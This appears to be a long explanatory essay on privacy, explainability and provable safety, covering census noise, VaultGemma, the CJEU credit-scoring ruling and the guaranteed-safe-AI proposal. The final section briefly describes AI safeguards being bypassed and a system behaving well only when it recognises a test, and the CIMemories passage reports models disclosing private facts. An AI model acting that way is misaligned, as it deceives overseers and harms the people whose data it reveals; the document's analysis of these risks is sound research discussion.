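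The state totals used to distribute seats in Congress had no noise added to them. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* describes Senator Jim Banks's false claim in 2025 that the noise had given Democrats extra seats.

### The 2026 ban and the next census

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the department's Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistics. The Bureau must now protect people by "coarsening", such as rounding or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the Bureau's leadership interprets the ban as covering both record swapping and differential privacy.

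Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, an open letter with many co-signatories, argues that coarsening can make data less useful and still leak. Her example is a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose that the breweries employ 40 people in North Bend and 25 in South Bend, and the bottlers 10 and 15. An agency that publishes only totals for two companies at a time might release these figures:

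- The two breweries employ 65 people.
- The two publicly owned companies employ 55.
- The two companies in South Bend employ 40.

Adding the first two figures counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting the third leaves 80, so the North Bend brewery employs 40 people.

The order makes accurate information a "primary objective". This is a value judgment, as was the committee's choice of 19.61, but the order gives no number for how much the coarsened tables may reveal. The Bureau also kept details of its old swapping method secret, but it could publish the code and settings of the 2020 system without weakening the protection. Critics could therefore dispute the exact value of ε.

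The Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy in 2030. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) now promises demonstration data in mid-2027, but the final method is still undecided. Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that the plans for redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarser data unusable. A new administration could revoke the order before the census. Another proposal would drop the questions about race and ethnicity, according to Can We Still Govern?'s *The 2030 Census is in Trouble*.

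### A language model with a privacy proof

Language models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them word for word. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model trained this way.

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to better fit a batch of text. Google's version limits how much any single piece of text can influence an adjustment, then adds random noise. Each of the 100,000 adjustments used about 518,000 pieces of text, so that their shared patterns stood out against the noise. Software added up the privacy loss over all the adjustments and arrived at ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

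The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), shows what the model lost in ability (scores in per cent):

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older recipe. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma also makes more false claims than Gemma 3. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its average factuality score on AI topics was 43.2 per cent, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 and 27.7 for GPT-2. On science topics, it scored hardly better than GPT-2.

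### One sequence or one person

The language model's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the census guarantee protects a person. If a phone number appears in only one sequence, ε = 2 means that the probability of any answer from the model must be within a factor of about 7.4 of what it would be if the model had not been trained on that sequence.

If the number appears in five sequences, removing it from the training data requires changing all five. Each change can multiply the probability of an answer by 7.4, so the total factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and δ grows too. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many sequences. People want this for the capital of France, but the formula gives no more protection to an address that someone has posted on five websites. Google's data could include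 the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee.

Google tested about a million training samples by giving VaultGemma 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for a Gemma 2 model twice its size. In one case, VaultGemma correctly completed a long string of random-looking characters.

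The researchers had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm where the model had learned these passages. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because Google's test used mostly rare text, which the guarantee covers, while the other test used repeated text, which it hardly covers. Sinha and McKenna write that protecting users instead of sequences would be better where developers know which data belong to whom, but developers usually do not know this for text from the web.

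### Checking the proof and the program

Computers can check many proofs of differential privacy. Suppose a program counts how many people in a database have diabetes and adds random noise. If the true count is 10 and the noise is 2.3, it releases 12.3. With one more patient, the count is 11, and the program releases the same number if the noise is 1.3. The noise usually follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from zero. The likelihoods of the two noise values therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which proves the guarantee.

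A type system automates such arguments. Ordinary types record whether a value is a number or a piece of text. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010), by Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce, adds types that also record how much one person can change a value. This is 1 for a count and 2 for twice the count. If a program doubles the count but adds only enough noise for the original count, the type checker rejects the claimed ε. LightDP pairs up noise values, much as in the diabetes example.

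These systems usually assume that the noise generator is correct, which can be a mistake. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that all four publicly available general-purpose systems for differential privacy broke their guarantee because they generated noise in floating-point arithmetic. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can add noise of 0.0123 to a true count of 0 and release 0.0123. If the true count is 1, releasing 0.0123 would require noise of −0.9877, which has four digits. The nearest possible values, −0.988 and −0.987, give 0.012 and 0.013, so anyone who sees 0.0123 knows that the count was 0. Real computers keep about 16 digits, but Mironov needed only a few queries to exploit the gaps between possible values.

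SampCert, which researchers including a team at Amazon presented in 2025, closes this gap. It contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs cover the general theory and programs that generate whole-number noise, which avoids rounding. Amazon uses these programs in its cloud services. The programs still depend on a good source of random bits, and someone has to choose ε and decide what counts as one person's data.

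### Privacy as appropriate flow

A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist has to send the exact diagnosis, so adding noise would make no sense. Most people would find this acceptable, but would object if the doctor sent the same message to the patient's employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term contextual integrity for the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it is passed on.

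In 2006, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum turned such norms into temporal logic, the kind of logic that expresses requirements such as "at every moment". A simplified rule about therapy notes could look like this:

G (sends(p, q, m) ∧ notes(m, s) → earlier authorises(s, p, q))

Some privacy rules permit messages and others restrict them. A message is acceptable if at least one rule permits it and it satisfies all the restrictions. For example, one restriction is that whenever p sends q a message containing therapy notes about s, s must already have authorised it. This restriction is a safety property.

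HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, contains many rules of this form. Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Datta showed in 2011 that a similar logic can express all 84 of its disclosure clauses. Their program checks a log of messages as far as it can and returns the remaining questions to a person. Some of these questions require judgment. For example, a hospital may disclose information if it believes "in good faith" that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. One can write believes_in_good_faith(p) as a predicate, but a log of messages does not show what someone believed.

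AI assistants have to apply such norms without a complete list of rules. *CIMemories* (2025), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each and asked them to write messages for various purposes. A fact about someone's health might belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of facts GPT-5 had revealed inappropriately at least once rose from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent. Running each prompt five times raised the share to 25.1 per cent, because the model revealed different facts each time. Models with lower rates of inappropriate disclosure often left out facts the task required.

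Software like CaMeL could block such messages if someone wrote down the norms. But people disagree about the norms, such as whether an assistant may mention a pregnancy to a user's manager when explaining an absence.

### Matching a theorem to a law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, and it mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person. Aloni Cohen and Nissim proposed a mathematical version of singling out in 2020. An attacker sees the published result and describes a person, for instance by date of birth, postcode and occupation. The attack succeeds if the description fits exactly one record in the data.

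An attacker who has seen no data can still guess a description that fits exactly one person. In a data set of 365 people, "born on 15 March" does so about 37 per cent of the time. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that a guess would almost never fit anyone in the data set.

They showed that k-anonymity, an older method, can fail this test. It makes records less detailed until each looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose five people share a published entry so detailed that it would fit hardly anyone else in the population. An attacker adds an arbitrary condition that each of the five meets with probability one in five. The combined description then fits exactly one of them about 41 per cent of the time. An official European opinion from 2014 had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

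Differential privacy does prevent such attacks if ε and δ are small enough. Suppose a description fits a random person with probability w. If the program has not seen a given person's record, the description fits that person with probability w. If it has, the probability is at most e^ε × w + δ. For n people, the attacker's chance of success is therefore at most

n × (e^ε × w + δ)

With a million people, w of one in a trillion, δ = 0 and ε = 1, this is less than three in a million. With ε = 17.14, the value for people in the 2020 census, the formula gives 28, which provides no guarantee because a probability cannot exceed 1. The argument also requires the records to be independent, which is doubtful for members of the same household.

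Cohen and Nissim conclude that a method does not make data anonymous under the GDPR if it allows this kind of singling out. They do not conclude that preventing it is enough, since the law also considers other ways of identifying people. Courts ultimately decide what the regulation means, and they could reject the mathematical definition.

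## Explainability: a refused phone contract and the right to reasons

The GDPR also requires companies to give people, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what this means for a woman it calls CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment.

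### What the Court required

Dun & Bradstreet, the company that had assessed CK's credit, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had met its duty, although the company had disclosed nothing further, so CK went to court again.

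The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what it disclosed.

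The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, because she cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must give an explanation even if the program is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

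Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much to disclose. CK may therefore not receive all of the information.

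Under this standard, the explanation must describe what was "actually applied", which someone with access to the program can check. The standard also concerns whether CK understands the explanation, which no analysis of the program can show.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. The article applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

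Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. An amendment that year postponed many duties for high-risk systems but not this article, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). However, the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk were also postponed, to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

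### A reason that guarantees the result

Researchers in formal methods have a precise definition of a reason for a decision. Let a be an applicant, f the program and S a set of facts about the applicant. S is sufficient if

for every x that agrees with a on all facts in S, f(x) = f(a)

In other words, the facts in S fix the result, whatever the other facts are. S is a formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, if it is sufficient and removing any fact would make it insufficient. Cooper and Bousdira's test for discrimination uses similar reasons.

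Suppose a lender approves people who have a high income and no past default, and also anyone who has a guarantor. An applicant has a low income, no past default and no guarantor, so the program refuses the loan. A tool can find the explanation by starting with all three facts and trying to drop each one:

1. Drop the low income. Someone with a high income, no default and no guarantor would get the loan, so the low income has to stay.
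2. Drop the clean record. Someone with a low income and no guarantor is refused with or without a past default, so this fact can go.
3. Drop the missing guarantor. Someone with a low income and a guarantor would get the loan, so this fact has to stay.

The explanation is "low income and no guarantor". The tool has a proof for the fact it dropped and a counterexample for each fact it kept. The counterexamples also show the applicant what would have changed the result, as the Court suggested. Either a high income or a guarantor would have been enough.

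A decision can have more than one explanation. If the applicant also had a past default, "low income and no guarantor" would still ensure the refusal, but so would "past default and no guarantor". The tool's answer would depend on which fact it tried to drop first. A lender could exploit this by always reporting the reason least likely to provoke a complaint. An applicant told only about income might find a better job and be refused again because of the default.

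### The cost of finding a reason

For a learned program, each attempt to drop a fact requires one run of a verifier. As with property φ₃ for the aircraft networks, the verifier fixes some inputs, lets the others vary, and checks the output. A program with 30 inputs therefore needs 30 runs. A photograph made up of 1.8 million numbers needs 1.8 million runs, which would take about three weeks at one second each.

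This procedure finds a reason from which no fact can be removed, but other facts may give a shorter one. Finding the shortest reason can be much harder, since 30 facts have more than a billion possible subsets.

The amount of computation also depends on the type of program. For a single decision tree, a tool can quickly discard the branches that contradict the fixed facts and check whether all remaining endings give the same answer. This check is useful even though people can read a tree themselves. If a tree for the lending rule tests for defaults first, the applicant's path includes the clean record, which played no part in guaranteeing the refusal.

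In a random forest, many trees vote, so the tool has to check combinations of endings. Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva reported in 2021 that a SAT solver could explain forests of the sizes common in practice. Neural networks are harder to explain. Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed such explanations in 2019 for networks with a single small hidden layer. Later work on image classifiers often lets the pixels outside the explanation vary only slightly, which gives a weaker guarantee. In the lending example, the guarantee would be that two facts fix the result as long as the applicant's age changes by no more than a year.

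Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that a problem can be NP-hard in general and still manageable in practice. Solvers for one widely used class of optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. This speedup may be enough for a credit program with a few dozen inputs, but it isn't enough for large language models.

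### The dispute over SHAP scores

Many companies use a different kind of explanation called SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It gives each fact about a person a number for its contribution to the result. SHAP starts from the average result for a population, reveals the facts one at a time, and records how each one changes the average. A fact's number is the mean of its changes over all possible orders.

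An invented example shows how the numbers can mislead. A phone company sets credit limits as follows:

| | Has a job | Has no job |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | €100 | €100 |
| New customer | €400 | €0 |

An existing customer without a job has a limit of €100. The formal explanation is simply that she is an existing customer, since her job makes no difference. If all four kinds of people are equally common, the average limit is €150, and SHAP calculates:

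1. If it reveals "existing customer" first, the average falls from €150 to €100. Revealing "no job" then changes nothing.
2. If it reveals "no job" first, the average falls from €150 to €50. Revealing "existing customer" then raises it to €100.
3. The mean change is therefore €0 for "existing customer" and −€50 for "no job".

SHAP attributes the whole effect to the customer's lack of a job, which made no difference to her limit, and none to the fact that determined it. If the company told her that having no job had lowered her limit by €50, she might look for work, but finding a job would leave her limit at €100.

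Xuanxiang Huang and Marques-Silva have used examples like this to argue that SHAP scores can mislead people about which facts matter. Defenders can reply that the scores measure something else. If all we know about someone is that she has no job, we should expect a lower limit than average. The calculation is correct, and it may help a developer who wants to know which facts affect a program's results across a population.

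For CK, however, the critics have the stronger case. She wants to know why she was refused and what would have changed the result, and she may not be able to learn either from a SHAP score. The scores also depend on the chosen population. If new customers with jobs became more common but the program and her data stayed the same, her scores could change, though the formal explanation would not.

### Knowing why you lost

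A formal explanation can exist without anyone telling the applicant about it. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, therefore define explainability by what a person is able to know. Their basic requirement is

G (ψ → there is an X such that K_a (X causes ψ))

Here ψ is an outcome, such as losing an auction, and a is the person who wants to know why. K_a means "a knows that". In this logic, a knows something if it is true in every run that has looked the same to a so far. A cause describes the smallest changes to a's own actions that would have avoided the outcome. The requirement is that whenever a loses, a knows what he or she could have done differently.

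Explaining an outcome requires that runs with different causes look different to the person affected. This is the opposite of noninterference, which requires that runs with different secrets look the same to an outsider.

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate this with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. Suppose Bidder 1 bids at the third step and loses to Bidder 2, who bid at the second. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first step, or with luck at the second, since the system settles ties at random. But if she sees only her own bids and whether the auction is open, then for all she knows, Bidder 2 bid at the first step and a bid at the second would have been too late. She therefore doesn't know the cause of her loss.

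The researchers compared this blind auction with one in which everyone sees all bids, and with one that sends a signal when the first bid arrives without revealing who made it. Their program checked each version with two to five bidders. These are the results for three or more:

| Auction | Bidder 1 knows which of her own actions caused the loss | Bidder 1 knows which actions of others caused it | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
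|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no | no | yes |
| All bids visible | yes | yes | no |
| Anonymous signal | yes | no | yes |

Each check took at most about ten seconds. With only two bidders, the signal no longer protects privacy, because a bidder who hears it without having bid knows that the other one did.

Rock paper scissors shows the same tension. A player who sees only that her rock lost can infer that her opponent chose paper and that scissors would have won. Some people play with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If her rock loses in that version, her opponent may have chosen paper or the well, so she doesn't know whether scissors or paper would have won. The extra option makes her loss harder to explain and her opponent's choice more private.

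The same conflict arose in CK's case. The expert wanted to give her a list of scores so that she could check the company's answer, but such a list could contain other people's data. Adding noise, as in differential privacy, would hide individuals but make it harder to check a particular score. Under the Court's solution, an authority examines the data. This protects other people, but CK has to trust the authority's check instead of making her own.

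The auction results concern small models with a known set of states. The largest reported example, a coin game for 12 players, has 4,096 transitions between states. A credit program with dozens of numerical inputs would first need a much simpler model, and someone would have to show that the simplification preserved the causes.

### From a proof to an explanation CK can use

Formal explanations suit the part of the Court's standard that concerns what the company "actually applied". An authority with access to the program could have checked whether "equal weighting" of CK's data led to a refusal. It could also have run a solver on the program and disclosed only the reason. This would not fully protect the company's secret, because people who collected enough reasons could reconstruct the rule.

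A correct reason may still be hard to use. Suppose a program gives one point for each of 30 yes-or-no facts and approves anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant with 10 points is missing the other 20. To guarantee the refusal, an explanation has to list 11 missing points, because the applicant could then reach at most 19. There are 167,960 such lists, all equally short. "You have 10 points and need 20" is much easier to understand, but it isn't a formal explanation as defined above, because it describes a total instead of listing facts.

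The logic of knowledge is limited in a different way, because it models people as perfect reasoners who remember everything they have seen and know how the system works. If CK had the complete formula and all her data, she would count as knowing why the operator refused her, even if working it out took a thousand steps, but the Court ruled that having the formula and the data is not enough.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by choosing simpler models. Vidal and Ferry note that several models often predict almost equally well while using different facts. A lender could choose one that uses five facts instead of 50 and lose little accuracy. Its explanations would be shorter, but an applicant would still learn very little from "low value on the neighbourhood index".

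People may still use a clear and simple model badly. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 3,800 participants models that either displayed or hid their calculations. Participants who saw a clear model that used few facts were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in. This matters for the right to contest a decision, because someone in CK's position needs to recognise when the program is wrong.

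A regulator could set a quantitative requirement for understanding, such as that at least 90 per cent of refused applicants can name a change that would have led to approval. Testers could check this with a sample of applicants, much as they estimate a failure rate, but they would have to choose the questions, the people and the pass mark. The Court set no such number, and CK might still not understand an explanation that 90 per cent of applicants do.

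## Specifying harm: the proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A credit program makes one kind of decision, so a court can at least say which decision needs explaining. A general-purpose AI system might write software, advise patients and order supplies, and nobody can list in advance every way it could hurt someone. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless want developers of dangerous systems to prove limits on the harm those systems can do. The paper's 17 authors include Wing, Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of the researchers behind Reluplex.

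They argue that testing cannot support such strong claims. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proposal has the same form as Wing's E, M ⊨ P, with the world model as a much larger E.

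The formal definition lets the world model return a set of probability distributions for each action, much as engineers can assume a range for how often a camera and a radar both miss a pedestrian. The verifier must then find a limit on harm that holds for every distribution in the set. The model can treat human behaviour the same way, by listing what people might do without assigning probabilities. As with the assumptions about other drivers, a very long list may leave the system with no useful action that passes verification.

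Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Levels | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | 1: people judge by intuition | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
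| Verifier | 0 to 10 | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a verifier of level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier measures how much it has not yet covered, and at level 9 it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. High levels for the world model and the verifier are not enough, though, if the specification is too narrow. A fully rigorous proof of the aircraft property φ₃ would arguably reach level 5 for the world model, since φ₃ concerns only the network's outputs, and level 9 for the verifier. But φ₃ is a narrow, hand-written specification of level 3, and the same networks steered aircraft into near collisions.

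The world model may also be wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for observations that contradict the model, and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready, though someone still has to estimate ε.

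### Why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs everywhere

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A very intelligent system may outwit its testers, but it cannot prove a false theorem.
2. A small, simple program can check a proof, however clever the system that wrote it.
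3. People can therefore use designs from an AI system they do not trust, provided that each design comes with a proof of safety and that machines refuse to run anything without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their proposal with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. The software that designs molecules, the chips that run it, the factories that make the chips, the DNA synthesisers and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so any of them could stop the attack. They expect that the programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code that a verifier can check. They acknowledge that this is controversial.

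The first two steps are sound, but the third works only if the proved property excludes every dangerous action. An AI system that cannot violate the proved property can still look for weaknesses the proof doesn't cover, such as the timing leaks left out of the seL4 proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Their paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, recommends a mix of methods, including testing.

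### Did the car harm Bob?

To require that a system "causes no serious harm", someone has to define harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that the 2024 proposal takes as a starting point. (Halpern is an author of both papers.)

In their example, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car on a motorway and will hit it within eight seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him and that he would have found a way round the obstacle if it had warned him.

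The model gives each outcome a utility u. This is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The model also has a default utility d, the standard against which to judge the outcome. Suppose that d = 1. The definition has three conditions:

- **H1:** the utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
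- **H3:** the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome.

An action that meets H1 and H2 is harmful. If it also meets H3, the harm is "strict". For Bob, the check goes like this:

1. His utility is 0.5, which is below 1, so H1 holds.
2. To test H2, imagine that the car had not steered into the fence, but keep fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car. Bob would have been unhurt, so H2 holds and the car harmed him.
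3. To test H3, let events take their course. Without the turn, the car hits the stationary car and Bob's utility falls to 0. This is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict.

The second step may seem odd here, since the car missed the stationary car only because it hit the fence, but the rule is useful in other cases. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. If we only ask what would have happened without the bombing, the drone harmed nobody, because the refugees would have died anyway. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the drone did harm them. This harm is strict because the alternative would have been equally bad rather than worse.

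Small changes to the model give different answers about the same crash:

| Model | Did the car harm Bob? |
|---|---|
| As above | yes, but not strictly |
| d = 0.5, because nobody can expect to escape such an emergency unhurt | no |
| The car could also have steered round the obstacle without injuring anyone | yes, strictly |
| "Cause" refers only to what would really have happened otherwise | no |

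The last row follows from the 2024 proposal's simplified account of causation, though the proposal acknowledges that the full definition is more complicated. In the third row, the result depends heavily on who lists the alternatives. A manufacturer that gives the car only two options, steering into the fence or doing nothing, can deny strict harm because it never built a better option.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, compares the outcome with that of a default action. If the default is to do nothing, the car did not harm Bob. Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues leave too much freedom in choosing which facts to keep fixed. Beckers and colleagues regard the freedom to choose d as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. By their definition, a waiter who gets no tip has suffered harm in the United States, but not in a country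 where nobody expects tips.

### From one driver to everyone

A specification for a general-purpose system could extend this definition to all the people it affects:

for every probability distribution that the world model allows,

P(there is a person p whom the system harms and d_p − u_p ≥ s) ≤ δ

Here u_p and d_p are the actual and default utilities of person p, s is the threshold for a serious loss, and δ is the limit on how often the system may cause one. The condition is a predicate. With s = 0.4 and d = 1, Bob's injury counts as serious.

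To use the formula, developers would need utilities and defaults for everyone the system might affect, a list of the actions the system could have taken instead, and equations that relate its outputs to their effects on people's lives. They would also have to decide how to treat small losses. A system that causes each of a million people a loss of 0.01 satisfies the formula, because no single loss reaches 0.4.

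Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, but they expect the models to have few variables in practice. That expectation is reasonable for a single crash, but a chatbot's medical advice is harder to model because its effects depend on the patient's body, the medicines they already take and whether they follow the advice.

A simpler proxy might be that hospital admissions do not rise. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match our judgement of harm in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it. Here, the system could meet the target by persuading injured people to stay at home.

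### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered flaws in the program but not the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software.

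Dickson's main example comes from the 2024 paper, which proposes an AI agent that checks DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The agent would have to verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The world model for this task is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Dickson considers such a model far out of reach. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may harm it over years.

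Even a perfect simulation would need data about the initial state of the body it simulates. Dickson points out that scientists at Google needed years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The problem is worse for disinformation, because nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's answer, and therefore whose minds the model should include.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday events, and that engineers have formal models built on it. If one accepts that these models can be derived reliably from physics, this answers the claim that we lack the basic laws, but not the point about data. The 2024 paper itself says in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone.

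His second reply is that engineers can design new systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify existing ones. This is a good answer for software and much hardware, as seL4 shows, but not for human bodies or societies, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

Omohundro also says that his main aim is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. Defenders of the 2024 proposal point to its narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A company could require the machine to refuse any order that matches a list of dangerous sequences. This requirement needs no simulated human body, so it avoids most of Dickson's objection, but it also guarantees less, because the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

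The same difference exists within software. A proof can show that a program resists a specified kind of attack, because the program's code is known. It is much harder to prove that the program will never damage anyone else's computer. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet, so the proof would need a model of that database too.

Finally, Dickson argues that a buyer cannot tell whether the machine they receive is the one described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This would help against changes made after manufacture, but buyers would still have to trust the factory or inspect the machine.

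The 2024 paper also argues that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. But a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs to understand only one plan that works.

### What ARIA set out to prove

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. His successor, Ammann, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan had two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

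The programme began in mid-2024 and has since changed direction twice. In 2025, it dropped a plan to give £18 million to a new organisation that would develop the machine learning needed for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

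ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems, such as energy networks and clinical trials, and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to strengthen society's defences and is due to end in late 2027.

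The change is consistent with Dickson's view that proofs suit software better than the physical world, but does not confirm that view, because ARIA gave urgency as its reason, not a failure to build world models. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and she wants a common language for models that combine software, physical motion and uncertainty.

One of Ammann's examples of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. By this standard, the car did not harm Bob. The programme also funds work on how affected people could help choose acceptable risks, which Ammann treats as an open problem.

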